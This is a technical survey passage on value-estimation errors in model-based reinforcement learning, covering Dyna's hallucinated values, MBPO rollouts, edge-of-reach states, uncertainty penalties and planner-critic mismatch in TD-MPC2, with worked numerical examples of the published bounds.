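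In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) propose the hallucinated value hypothesis as one possible cause of Dyna's failures. It holds that planning updates make it harder to learn a good policy when they move the values of real states towards those of simulated states. If a simulated state doesn't exist in the environment, the agent can't visit it, so real experience never corrects its estimated value, which depends only on the critic's initial weights and how the critic generalises. States that exist but rarely occur have a similar problem.

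They tested the hypothesis in BorderWorld, a 42 × 42 grid with an outer border of unreachable cells and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the centre. The model was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border, and all value estimates started at 1.

For example, if γ is 0.99, a cell next to the border and 30 steps from the goal has a true value of about 0.75. The model predicts that going west leads to a border cell whose estimated value is 1, so the planning target is 0.99. If the agent tries this move and the wall stops it, the real target is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98. The next planning update raises the estimate to 0.99 again, so the agent may keep walking into the wall.

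Aminmansour and colleagues ran each of five Dyna variants 30 times for 250,000 steps. The three variants that update real states towards simulated ones improved only slightly before levelling off. After 100,000 steps, their value estimates were high for cells near the border, although only the goal gives a reward. In two of them, planning also lowered the estimates for the border cells themselves. This might eventually have removed the error, but far too slowly to help the agent. The two variants that never bootstrap from a simulated state learned the task.

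### Simulating backwards from real states

Both successful variants use a predecessor model, which predicts the state and reward that came before a given state. Starting from a real state, the agent simulates one step backwards and updates the simulated state's estimated value towards that of the real one. If the simulated state is impossible, the error affects an estimate that the agent is unlikely to need.

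Going further back with one-step updates would bring the problem back. From a cell next to the border, the model might step back into the border and then out again, and the second update would move a real cell towards the value of a border cell. Aminmansour and colleagues avoid this with multi-step updates that always end in the real state s_t. After n steps back, the target for the simulated state is

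$$\hat r_{t-n+1}+\gamma\hat r_{t-n+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\hat r_t+\gamma^n\max_{a}\hat Q(s_t,a)$$

They also tested three standard tasks, Catcher, Puddleworld and Cartpole, with models learned from 100,000 transitions and no deliberate flaws. With a fixed model, the multi-step predecessor method did best on all three. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three variants that bootstrap from simulated states did worse than Q-learning without planning.

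Continuing to train the model during the task generally helped the variants that simulate forwards, but the multi-step predecessor method remained ahead on Catcher and Puddleworld. Further training corrects the model only where the agent goes. The agent seeks out states whose values it overestimates, and so collects new data there, but it avoids states whose values it underestimates.

The benchmark results support the hypothesis less directly than the BorderWorld results do, because they compare performance rather than value errors. Multi-step updates also spread rewards faster, which could account for some of the improvement. The one-step predecessor variant helps separate the two effects. It never bootstraps from a simulated state, yet it did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, where spreading rewards quickly is important, so avoiding hallucinated values is not always enough for good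 performance.

Predecessor models have another difficulty, since the policy affects which states usually come before a given state. If two states lead to the same next state, the model favours the one the policy visited more often. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting the model's training data with a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy keeps changing.

### Model-based value expansion

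Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, simulate forwards but reduce the critic's share of the target. They run the policy in the model for H steps, add up the rewards and use the critic only for what comes after:

$$\hat V_H(s_0)=\hat r_0+\gamma\hat r_1+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1}+\gamma^H\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

If the model is exact, the rewards are correct and the only error comes from the critic's estimate for the last state. Let ν be the distribution of starting states and ν_H the distribution of states that the policy reaches H steps later. The mean squared error (MSE) is then

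$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\nu}(\hat V_H)=\gamma^{2H}\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\nu_H}(\hat V)$$

At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the factor γ^{2H} is 0.82. A factor below 1 does not guarantee an improvement, because it multiplies the critic's mean squared error on the states ten steps later, not on the starting states. Suppose the critic has a root mean square error of 5 on the starting states and 10 on the later ones. Value expansion then gives an error of γ^H × 10 = 0.904 × 10 = 9.0, which is worse than the 5 from using the critic directly.

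Feinberg and colleagues require the critic to be at least as accurate on the imagined states as on the real ones where the rollouts start. They note that this condition rarely holds in practice, because the critic trains on states from the replay buffer, while the current policy leads to other states. With an imperfect model, their error bound also contains a term proportional to the model's squared prediction error.

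Their solution is to train the critic on the imagined states as well. Each state in the rollout gets a target from the steps that remain:

$$y_t=\sum_{i=t}^{H-1}\gamma^{i-t}\hat r_i+\gamma^{H-t}\hat Q\left(\hat s_H,\pi(\hat s_H)\right)$$

The starting state has an H-step target, and the state just before the end has a one-step target.

To test whether the shift in states matters, they replaced the learned model with the true simulator on a version of HalfCheetah. Without training the critic on imagined states, performance improved for small H but got worse beyond a certain length. With that training, longer rollouts kept helping, although by less and less. The simulator made no errors, so model inaccuracy can't explain the harm from long rollouts. At H = 30, the critic's predictions also matched the observed returns more closely than those of ordinary DDPG, which is direct evidence that value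 expansion reduced value error.

With learned models, Feinberg and colleagues used H = 10 on two tasks but only H = 3 on a walking robot, because their network could not predict its dynamics well enough. The improvement over DDPG was smaller on the robot. Value expansion also outperformed a method that stores imagined transitions in a separate buffer. Feinberg and colleagues suspect that the stored transitions become outdated as the policy changes, and that training on them requires extra updates that change the actor too much.

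Even with this solution, every target in a rollout depends on the value estimate for its last state, which that rollout does not train. To train that estimate, the agent relies on similar states appearing earlier in other rollouts or in the real data.

### Short rollouts branched from real data

Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) trains soft actor-critic on large numbers of short rollouts. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method after examining whether theory justifies using a model at all.

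Let ε_m be the model's total variation error on the states of the data-collecting policy, and let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between that policy and the current one. Under the current policy, with rewards of at most r_max, a full-length rollout can overestimate the true return by at most

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi\right)$$

This grows with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma. If both errors are 0.001, γ is 0.99 and r_max is 1, the policy's return in the model has to improve by almost 60 before the bound guarantees any improvement in the real environment, and no return can exceed 100.

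A branched rollout starts from a state that an earlier policy visited and follows the current policy in the model for only k steps. Dyna's original planning update is the case k = 1. The possible overestimate is now

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+2\epsilon_\pi+k\,(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)\right]$$

Longer rollouts reduce the dependence on the old policy but add more model error. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first term in the brackets by γ^k ε_π and raises the last by ε_m + 2ε_π. The increase is at least twice the decrease, so the bound is best at k = 0, where no model is used.

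Janner and colleagues argue that the term 2ε_π is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the model doesn't generalise to new policies. They trained models on data from one policy and measured their errors on later ones. The error increased as the policies diverged, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's error under the current policy, their revised bound on the overestimate simplifies to

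$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right]$$

Adding a step to a k-step rollout helps as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′, where ε_π is the policy shift and ε_m′ is the model error. At γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 11 steps if ε_m′ is 90% of ε_π, 69 steps if it is half, and zero if it is at least as large as ε_π.

However, the bound is a poor guide to choosing k. With ε_π = 0.01 and ε_m′ = 0.009, it falls only from 200 at k = 0 to 198.9 at k = 11, and both values exceed the largest possible return. The bound shows how a model could help, but the evidence that short rollouts work comes from experiments. Janner and colleagues report that MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones.

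MBPO's model is an ensemble of networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. At every step of a rollout, the algorithm picks one network at random, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any single network. Because rollouts start from states throughout the replay buffer, they can be much shorter than the task and still cover its later stages.

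*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the replay buffer determines both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts start. Rollouts under the current policy then move the critic's training data closer to what that policy would visit. The paper's method adapts each rollout's length to the model's uncertainty instead of using a fixed length k. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, simulated transitions often outnumber real ones by a factor of 5 to 20 in MBPO's updates once the model is reliable enough.

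### States at the edge of reach

Short rollouts limit how much model errors accumulate, but they can also leave the critic untrained on states whose values its targets use. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but none can reach it earlier.

Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most one cell per step. The recorded data cover cells 0 to 10, and rollouts start from recorded states and last five steps. A rollout can pass through cells 11 to 14 and continue, but it can reach cell 15 only at its end. The critic's updates therefore use the estimate for cell 15 without ever training it. Suppose also that all true values are zero but the critic gives cell 15 a value of 50. If the policy moves right, the updates spread this error to earlier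 cells. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimates become 49.5 for cell 14 and 47.5 for cell 10. Because the network generalises, raising the estimate for cell 14 may also raise the one for cell 15, and the estimates can then keep growing.

Cell 15 is a real state, not a hallucinated one, and the problem occurs even if the model is perfect. An online agent can eventually visit the cell and add it to the buffer. An offline agent has a fixed set of starting states, so more rollouts of the same length don't help.

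Sims and colleagues demonstrated this in a two-dimensional task where each action shifts the agent's position. Rollouts started in a central square and used the true dynamics, but lasted only 10 of the task's 30 steps. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for states and actions outside the data, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

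They then repeated the experiment, inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. These made up 0.4% of the states during training, but correcting their values was enough for the agent to learn the task. This is strong evidence that value errors at these states caused the earlier failure in this task, since the experiment corrected no other estimates.

### Uncertainty penalties

Offline methods based on MBPO usually add a penalty where the model is uncertain. Three well-known examples measure uncertainty in different ways.

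- MOPO subtracts a multiple of the largest predicted spread in the ensemble from the reward. If network i predicts a Gaussian with covariance Σ_i, the new reward is r̂ − λ max_i ‖Σ_i(s, a)‖, where the bars denote the size of the matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- MOReL looks for the largest disagreement between any two networks and penalises the reward for state-action pairs in unexplored regions.
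- MOBILE computes Bellman targets with the different models and lowers the critic's target when they disagree.

These penalties can greatly reduce the value. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from the reward at every step lowers the value by 50.

All three penalties are meant to deal with model errors, so they should be unnecessary with a perfect model. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing MOBILE's learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged, including the short rollouts. The penalty is then zero, so MOPO and MOReL would give the same results. The table gives scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own method.

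| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average of nine datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

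MOBILE failed almost completely on all three Walker2d datasets and two of the three Hopper datasets, but lost little on two of the HalfCheetah datasets. (The figure of 72.2 for HalfCheetah medium is doubtful because the paper also reports a 7% drop, which would mean about 69, but the loss is small either way.) The theory allows for such differences, since edge-of-reach states only do harm if rollouts reach them.

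Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties work largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also likely to be. A penalty on uncertainty therefore discourages the policy from going there, even if the model's predictions are good.

MOBILE fails in the experiment with true dynamics because its penalty disappears while the rollouts stay short. The same procedure without a penalty also produced exploding values with a learned model on Walker2d medium-expert, so the experiment doesn't show that an accurate model is harmful in itself. With an exact simulator, one could run full-length rollouts.

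The evidence that edge-of-reach states cause the trouble is more indirect when the model is learned. On D4RL, the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones, whereas the value estimates would have required rewards of about 10⁸, so exaggerated rewards were not the cause. The model could still have predicted impossible states with overestimated values, although these would do the most damage if they also occurred only at the end of rollouts. Sims and colleagues also found that the usual penalties correlated positively with the disagreement among several critics, but both should increase with distance from the data, whether model errors or edge-of-reach states matter more.

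RAVL's performance is better evidence. RAVL uses the minimum over an ensemble of critics in the target, with no penalty on model uncertainty. In offline learning without a model, such a minimum mostly lowers the values of actions missing from the data. In RAVL, the rollouts already contain the current policy's actions, so the critics disagree mainly about states on which they have not trained, and the policy is freer to depart from the recorded behaviour. With learned models, RAVL's average was close to MOBILE's, which suggests that penalties for model errors are largely unnecessary on these datasets. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate. In other tasks, model errors and critic errors on untrained states may both matter, and RAVL can be combined with an uncertainty penalty.

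### More accurate models with the same penalties

If the penalties prevent overestimation by accident, a better model could hurt performance by shrinking them. VIPO, a 2025 method from Chen and colleagues, is an indirect test of this because it changes only how an existing algorithm trains its model.

VIPO estimates the behaviour policy's value function in two ways. One estimate, V_d, comes from the recorded transitions, and the other, V_m, comes from transitions that the model predicts. The loss for the model includes the difference between them:

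$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\left[\log\hat P(s',r\mid s,a)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_0}\left[\left(V_d(s)-V_m(s)\right)^2\right]$$

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. An accurate model should give the same values as the data, but agreement doesn't prove that either estimate is right. The comparison also covers only the behaviour policy, not the policy the agent will eventually learn.

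The average squared prediction error on held-out transitions from twelve D4RL datasets fell 30%, from 0.173 to 0.121. More than half of this reduction came from the HalfCheetah medium dataset. Without that dataset, the reduction is about 17%.

With MOBILE's policy training, the VIPO model raised the average score from 80.0 to 83.6 and improved all twelve results. With MOPO's policy training, it raised the average from 70.3 to 76.5, but five of the twelve scores fell, and the large gains on Hopper medium and medium-expert account for the whole increase in the average. In Chen and colleagues' own results, MOReL scores higher than VIPO on the random datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, although they describe VIPO as better than previous methods on every task.

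So a moderately better model didn't cause the collapse that Sims and colleagues observed. This is compatible with their explanation, because the models in VIPO's ensemble still disagree and the penalties remain. Chen and colleagues report only prediction errors and scores, so it is unclear whether the final critic's value error also fell.

The VIPO paper also tested whether MOPO's uncertainty measure responds to missing data. It took a sample of 1,000 transitions from a Walker2d dataset and removed increasing shares of the roughly 50,000 transitions in and around it. MOPO's uncertainty did not rise consistently as data was removed, and it fell when almost all of these transitions were gone, possibly because a network fitted to one example can predict it with very little spread. MOPO's penalty can therefore be weakest where data is scarcest and the agent most needs it. With VIPO's loss, the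 same uncertainty measure rose as expected.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, also object to using uncertainty as a substitute for model error. In a one-dimensional gridworld, they found that even a slight bias in the model caused both overestimated and underestimated values and changed the final policy. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, and adjusts the reward by an estimate of log(P/P̂). Averaged over the model's predictions, this adjustment is minus the KL divergence between the model and the environment, so it lowers the reward most where the model is most wrong. A second classifier compares the current policy's actions with those in the data, and its adjustment encourages the policy to move away from recorded behaviour.

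### Model data for 5% of each batch

MAD-TD uses a model more narrowly, to train the critic on the current policy's actions in states from the replay buffer. Voelcker and colleagues first measured how badly a critic generalises to these actions. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk, without using model-generated data. The critic already had a regularised architecture and took the minimum of two estimates.

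They set aside 5% of the transitions for validation. At regular intervals, they reset the simulator to the validation states, took an action from the current policy and recorded the real outcome. The loss was higher on the held-out data than on the training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. Because the held-out transitions come from the same distribution as the training data, ordinary overfitting can't explain the further increase on the policy's actions.

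These losses are Bellman errors, but the experiment also compared value estimates with returns. The critic overestimated more as the number of updates per environment step increased from 1 to 8 and then to 16. The early overestimation took a long time to fade, but the estimates did not diverge permanently because new data kept arriving.

MAD-TD replaces 5% of each training batch with simulated transitions, each a single step from a real state using the current policy's action. This closed the gap in the critic's error between held-out data and the current policy's actions, and it eliminated the early overestimation on all the difficult humanoid and dog tasks. As the number of updates increased, performance on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without the simulated data but improved or stayed the same with it. Even with the simulated data, only the running task improved much.

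Further experiments support the proposed mechanism. When the simulated transitions used random actions, performance fell almost to the level without model data, so extra data alone helped little. Shrinking the model made performance steadily worse, but even a network with 64 hidden units gave some benefit. Periodically resetting the networks, which a competing method needed to perform reliably, hardly helped MAD-TD.

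Voelcker and colleagues give two reasons why a model might generalise better than a critic. First, the actor constantly searches for actions that the critic overestimates, but this search does not cause the model's errors. Second, early in training, when data are scarce, a slightly wrong estimate is better than one that diverges.

The small share of model data also limits the damage from model errors. Consider again the robot that earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of failing, with a model that omits the risk. If real and simulated transitions cover the same states and actions, and a share α of the updates comes from the model, the critic converges to

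$$V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma\left[\alpha+0.99\,(1-\alpha)\right]}$$

The true value is 50.25 at γ = 0.99. The critic estimates 51.5 with 5% model data, 85.8 when simulated transitions outnumber real ones by 5 to 1, and 95.5 at 20 to 1. For an action that the real data don't contain, however, the model is the only source of information, so the critic takes on the model's full one-step error even with 5% model data.

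MBPO can use far more simulated data than MAD-TD because its models are accurate enough on many standard tasks and longer rollouts train the critic on new states. Voelcker and colleagues found that MAD-TD worked well with a wide range of shares of simulated data, so 5% is not a critical threshold.

### Critics trained mainly inside world models

Some agents train their policy and critic almost entirely on simulated experience. Feinberg and colleagues describe an early example, ME-TRPO, which uses real data only to train an ensemble of models. The Dreamer agents encode observations as compact latent states and run rollouts in this latent space, so they don't need to predict full images at every step.

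Dreamer's critic learns from λ-returns, which combine targets of different lengths:

$$G^\lambda_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat V(\hat s_{t+1})+\lambda\,G^\lambda_{t+1}\right],\qquad G^\lambda_H=\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

In the target for a state n steps before the end of a rollout, the value estimate for the last state has a weight of γ^n λ^{n−1}. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.42 for n = 15. The estimate still strongly affects the target, and the critic has to learn the last state's value from other rollouts.

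Training in the model removes much of the mismatch between the critic's training data and its queries, because the same policy generates both in the same model. But the critic then learns the policy's value in the model. In the robot example, it would converge to 100 instead of 50.25, and its Bellman residual inside the model would be zero. More simulated training can't reveal this error, so finding it requires real experience, used either to improve the model or to update the critic on real transitions.

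Edge-of-reach states may also matter in latent rollouts. Sims and colleagues added RAVL's ensemble of critics to DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer agent, and got the best results reported until then on a set of offline tasks with image observations. This suggests that pessimism about values can help even when the model doesn't predict observations directly. The scores alone don't show whether the ensemble corrected untrained values at the end of rollouts or compensated for errors in the world model.

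## Planning with a learned terminal value

A decision-time planner queries the critic for a terminal value at the end of every action sequence it considers. An error in this value can therefore change the agent's next action without any further training. The planner also changes which data the agent collects, and this can make the critic less accurate even when the model is good.

### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

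Model predictive control (MPC) plans at decision time and replans after every action. TD-MPC2 is a leading MPC agent for continuous control. It encodes each observation as a latent state and learns a model that predicts latent states and rewards, along with five critics and a policy network.

1. Run the policy network in the model to get 24 sequences of three actions. Draw another 488 sequences from a normal distribution centred on the plan from the previous step.
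2. Roll all 512 sequences out in the model and score each one.
3. Keep the 64 best sequences and give higher scores more weight. A sequence that scores 2 below the best gets 37% of its weight.
4. Move the normal distribution to the weighted mean and spread of these 64, and repeat. There are six rounds in total.
5. Draw one of the final 64 sequences according to the weights, execute its first action and discard the rest.

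As in value expansion, the score is the sum of the discounted predicted rewards and the terminal value, which the critic computes for the policy network's action. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, three predicted rewards contribute 2.97 and a correct terminal value contributes 97.03, so almost the whole score comes from the critic, although only the differences between sequences affect the choice. If all 512 sequences were equally good and their terminal values had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring sequence would be overestimated by about 3.

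The search is expensive. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, count 9,216 model evaluations for every action (512 sequences, six rounds and three steps).

### The lookahead bound

Looking further ahead reduces the weight of the terminal value but relies more on the model. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, describe this trade-off with a bound from Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2022). Let ξ be the largest difference between the critic and the optimal value function, ε_m the model's largest total variation error, and ε_p the amount by which the search can miss the best sequence. With rewards between 0 and R_max and value estimates between 0 and V_max, the loss from planning H steps ahead, compared with the optimal policy, is at most

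$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\epsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\gamma^t+\gamma^H H\,V_{\max}\right)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\xi\right]$$

At γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks the terminal error by only 3% over three steps and takes 69 steps to halve it, while the model term grows with H. The table gives both terms for a critic error of 10, a model error of 0.1%, rewards of up to 1 and values of up to 100.

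| Steps planned (H) | Terminal error | Model error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 9.70 | 0.29 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 9.04 | 0.95 | 9.99 |
| 69 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 9.95 |

Each extra step initially removes about 0.1 from the terminal error and adds about 0.1 of model error, so planning further ahead gains almost nothing here. With a more accurate model or a worse critic, longer plans would help.

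The factor in front of the brackets applies to an agent that carries out all H planned actions before planning again. With a perfect model and search, the bound for such an agent falls from 198ξ at H = 1 to 65ξ at H = 3. An agent that replans at every step makes the same choices as a greedy agent whose critic has received H − 1 exact Bellman updates, so its loss can reach 2γ^Hξ/(1 − γ), or 194ξ at H = 3. It can accept a small loss now to reach an overestimated state three steps away, then abandon that plan for a similar one before it gets there. Lin and colleagues state the first bound for an agent that replans at every step, for which it is too low. Their more cautious claim, that lookahead reduces the dependence on the critic by a factor of γ^{H−1}, does hold, but the reduction is 2% for three steps.

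The bound also measures the critic's error, ξ, against the value of the optimal policy. TD-MPC2's critic estimates the value of the policy network, so if that policy is far from optimal, ξ is large even when the critic's estimates are perfect.

### A perfect model and a perfect critic

Search can fail even when the planner has the true model and the true values. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of states where only the last state gives a reward. One of A actions moves the agent forward, and every other action leads to a state with no reward and no way out. The planner samples m random sequences of n actions and picks the one with the highest score.

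Only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences stays on the chain, so the probability of sampling it at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With ten actions and 1,000 sampled sequences, the chance that at least one sequence stays on the chain is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten steps. The critic's correct values don't help, because the planner uses them only at the end of each sequence, and by then nearly every sequence has left the chain. A one-step search with the same critic would almost certainly find the right action.

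The example shows why planners need good proposals, but it applies less to agents that already have them. If a policy network chose the right action 90% of the time, a ten-step rollout would have a 35% chance of staying on the chain, and at least one of 24 rollouts would almost certainly do so. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that TD-MPC2 uses a policy to narrow its search, but they still expect difficulties when the policy is imperfect or the task requires a precise sequence of actions.

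### The critic evaluates a policy that does not act

In TD-MPC2, the planner, π_H, chooses the actions that generate the training data, but the policy network, π, supplies the next action in the critic's targets. This difference between the acting policy and the evaluated policy is called policy mismatch. Using the planner to choose the next action in the targets would remove the mismatch, but it would require a separate search for each of the 256 samples in a training batch.

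The policy network is in much the same position as the passive agent in the experiments by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, because it doesn't try the actions that its critic overestimates. The planner may reject those actions because the model predicts poor rewards for them, and the overestimates then remain in the critic's targets.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of six states, two of which are terminal. The rewards are known and the planner looks one step ahead, but the critic is wrong about the terminal states. When the agent starts on the left, it always reaches the better terminal state, with a reward of 10. It never visits the other one, so the error there persists. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse terminal state.

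For example, suppose the worse terminal state is worth 2, but the critic estimates its value as 12 and the better state's as 10. From the left, the route to the worse state has a reward of −5 and the other route has a reward of 0. Ignoring discounting, the planner scores the routes at 12 − 5 = 7 and 10, so it chooses correctly but gets no information about the error. From the right, both routes have a reward of 0, so the scores are 12 and 10 and the agent chooses the worse state.

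An agent that simply moved towards the highest state value would visit the overestimated state from the left and correct the estimate at once. However, a greedy agent whose critic estimated Q(s, a) and had already learned the penalty of 5 would take the same route as the planner. The contrast therefore depends on the kind of greedy agent. The planner's error also lasts only until an episode starts on the right, and Lin and colleagues describe it as a delay in correcting the critic.

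Lin and colleagues argue that in larger tasks the mismatch between the planner's policy and the network's reinforces itself, because value errors accumulate over rounds of policy improvement and drive the two policies further apart. Their theorem bounds the performance gap between planner and network after each round. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the bound is at least 66 times the gap from the previous round, so it soon exceeds any possible gap. They call the bound quite loose but still conclude that one can always expect a relatively large gap. An upper bound can't show that the gap will be large, so their argument depends on measurements.

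### Value errors in TD-MPC2

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates at the start of an episode with the average discounted return of 100 episodes in which the policy network chose the actions. The critic overestimated by 15% on Hopper-Stand, a task with four action dimensions, and by 231% on Dog-Trot, which has many more. They also tested two HumanoidBench tasks in which a simulated humanoid robot with two dexterous hands has 61 action dimensions. The overestimate was 746% on a task with slopes (h1hand-slide) and 2159% on a running task (h1hand-run).

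Percentages like these are so high partly because the network performs poorly, which means the error is divided by a small return. If its true return were 5, an error of 2159% would mean an estimate of about 113. The same absolute error of 108 would be only 108% of a return of 100.

Other measurements confirm that the network is much weaker than the planner. On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DM Control), a standard set of simulated control tasks with scores from 0 to 1,000, Spieler and Behnke report an average of 657 for TD-MPC2 with its planner and 367 for the network alone. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, found almost no gap on Walker Run but a large one on Humanoid Run and Dog Run. On the latter two, the planner's estimated improvement over the network's own action sequences kept growing during training. (That estimate uses the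 learned model and critic, so it could itself be inflated, but the returns show a gap as well.)

Planning further ahead doesn't remove the critic's error. Lin and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on h1hand-run for two million steps with planning horizons of one and three. The value error grew almost linearly with a horizon of one. With a horizon of three, it grew faster at first and then more slowly. The agent performed better with the longer horizon, but both versions substantially overestimated values.

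### Adding a planner to MR.Q

MR.Q learns a model similar to TD-MPC2's but normally doesn't plan with it. It predicts the next latent state and the reward only to learn useful features, and its policy network chooses the actions. Chang and colleagues tested MR.Q with TD-MPC2's planner, and TD-MPC2 without the planner, on 12 DM Control tasks and five robots from Gym, another standard collection of simulated tasks.

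Planning improved MR.Q on one of the 17 tasks and TD-MPC2 on 12. MR.Q predicted latent states over the planner's three steps more accurately than TD-MPC2 on most tasks, so a worse model can't be the main reason planning helped it on fewer tasks. The table compares the agents on six tasks. In the table, the error is the average absolute difference between the planner's score for a three-step rollout, including the terminal value, and the true return. The change is the effect of planning on the episode score.

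| Task | MR.Q, error | MR.Q, change | TD-MPC2, error | TD-MPC2, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 4.0 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Humanoid walk | 14.9 | −291 | 40.6 | +273 |
| Hopper stand | 3.1 | −28 | 33.9 | +236 |
| Dog stand | 15.5 | −238 | 3.7 | −349 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 208 | −8,395 | 59.7 | +6,502 |
| Ant (Gym) | 137 | +166 | 539 | −1,901 |

On Humanoid stand, MR.Q's error was a tenth of TD-MPC2's, but planning made MR.Q perform much worse. Chang and colleagues measured these errors along the trajectories of trained agents, so the errors could still be large on the hundreds of other sequences that a planner compares.

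They then compared the critics' estimates with the returns of the policy that actually acts. They restarted the simulator from each of 50 recorded state-action pairs and ran the agent to the end of the episode 100 times per pair. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation in nearly every environment. The overestimation was lowest on Ant, the only one of the 17 tasks where planning helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation was high on the five tasks where its network did better without the planner. This correlation across tasks fits the idea that overestimation makes planning harmful, but it is only a correlation.

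### Two measurements against different policies

The two studies define value error relative to different policies. Lin and colleagues use the return of the policy network, which the critic is trained to evaluate. For agents that plan, Chang and colleagues use the return of the planner. The two errors are related by

$$\hat V-V^{\pi_H}=\left(\hat V-V^{\pi}\right)-\left(V^{\pi_H}-V^{\pi}\right)$$

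Suppose the network's true value is 20, the planner's is 60 and the critic's estimate is 66. The critic's overestimate is 230% relative to the network but 10% relative to the planner. When planning improves the return, a critic that overestimates the planner's return must overestimate the network's return by more.

The reverse can happen when planning hurts. If the network's true value is 60 and the planner's is only 20, a critic that evaluates the network perfectly appears to overestimate by 200%. This could explain some of the overestimation in MR.Q with planning, since planning lowered its scores so much. But the size of the effect is unclear, because that agent's network also learned from the planner's data and may have been poor itself.

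The studies also average over different states. Lin and colleagues use only start states, where they expect errors from later states to have accumulated, while Chang and colleagues use states throughout the episode. The two studies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same agent.

### Constraining the policy network

Lin and colleagues reduce the mismatch by keeping the policy network close to the planner. Their agent, TD-M(PC)², stores the planner's action distribution μ with each transition and trains the network to maximise

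$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\hat Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\right]$$

The second term rewards randomness, and the third rewards actions that the planner was likely to take, so the critic has to evaluate fewer actions missing from the data. The planner remains unrestricted, which matters for exploration. The constraint applies only once value estimates pass a small threshold, because applying it earlier sometimes prevented the agent from learning.

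This greatly reduced overestimation on the four tasks described above. On the HumanoidBench tasks with hands, the average score after two million steps was more than twice TD-MPC2's. The improvement on DM Control was slight and came mostly from the dog tasks.

On Dog-Trot and h1hand-run, Lin and colleagues also tried a much weaker constraint (β = 0.05 instead of 1) and a network trained purely by imitation. All versions performed similarly, so on these tasks, at least, the policy network seems to need little or no improvement from the critic's gradient, as long as it stays close to the planner's actions.

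### Imitating the planner

Bootstrapped MPC goes further and always trains the network by imitation. The network learns to match the planner's action distribution and then supplies proposals for the next search. Instead of Q(s, a), the critic learns a state value V(s), with targets from one step of the current network in the model:

$$y=\hat r\left(s,\pi(s)\right)+\gamma\hat V(\hat s')$$

The network now selects the action in the target's first step, so the critic does not depend on recorded actions. The target depends on the model instead, and it became less reliable with longer rollouts, probably because the model learned to predict only a few steps ahead.

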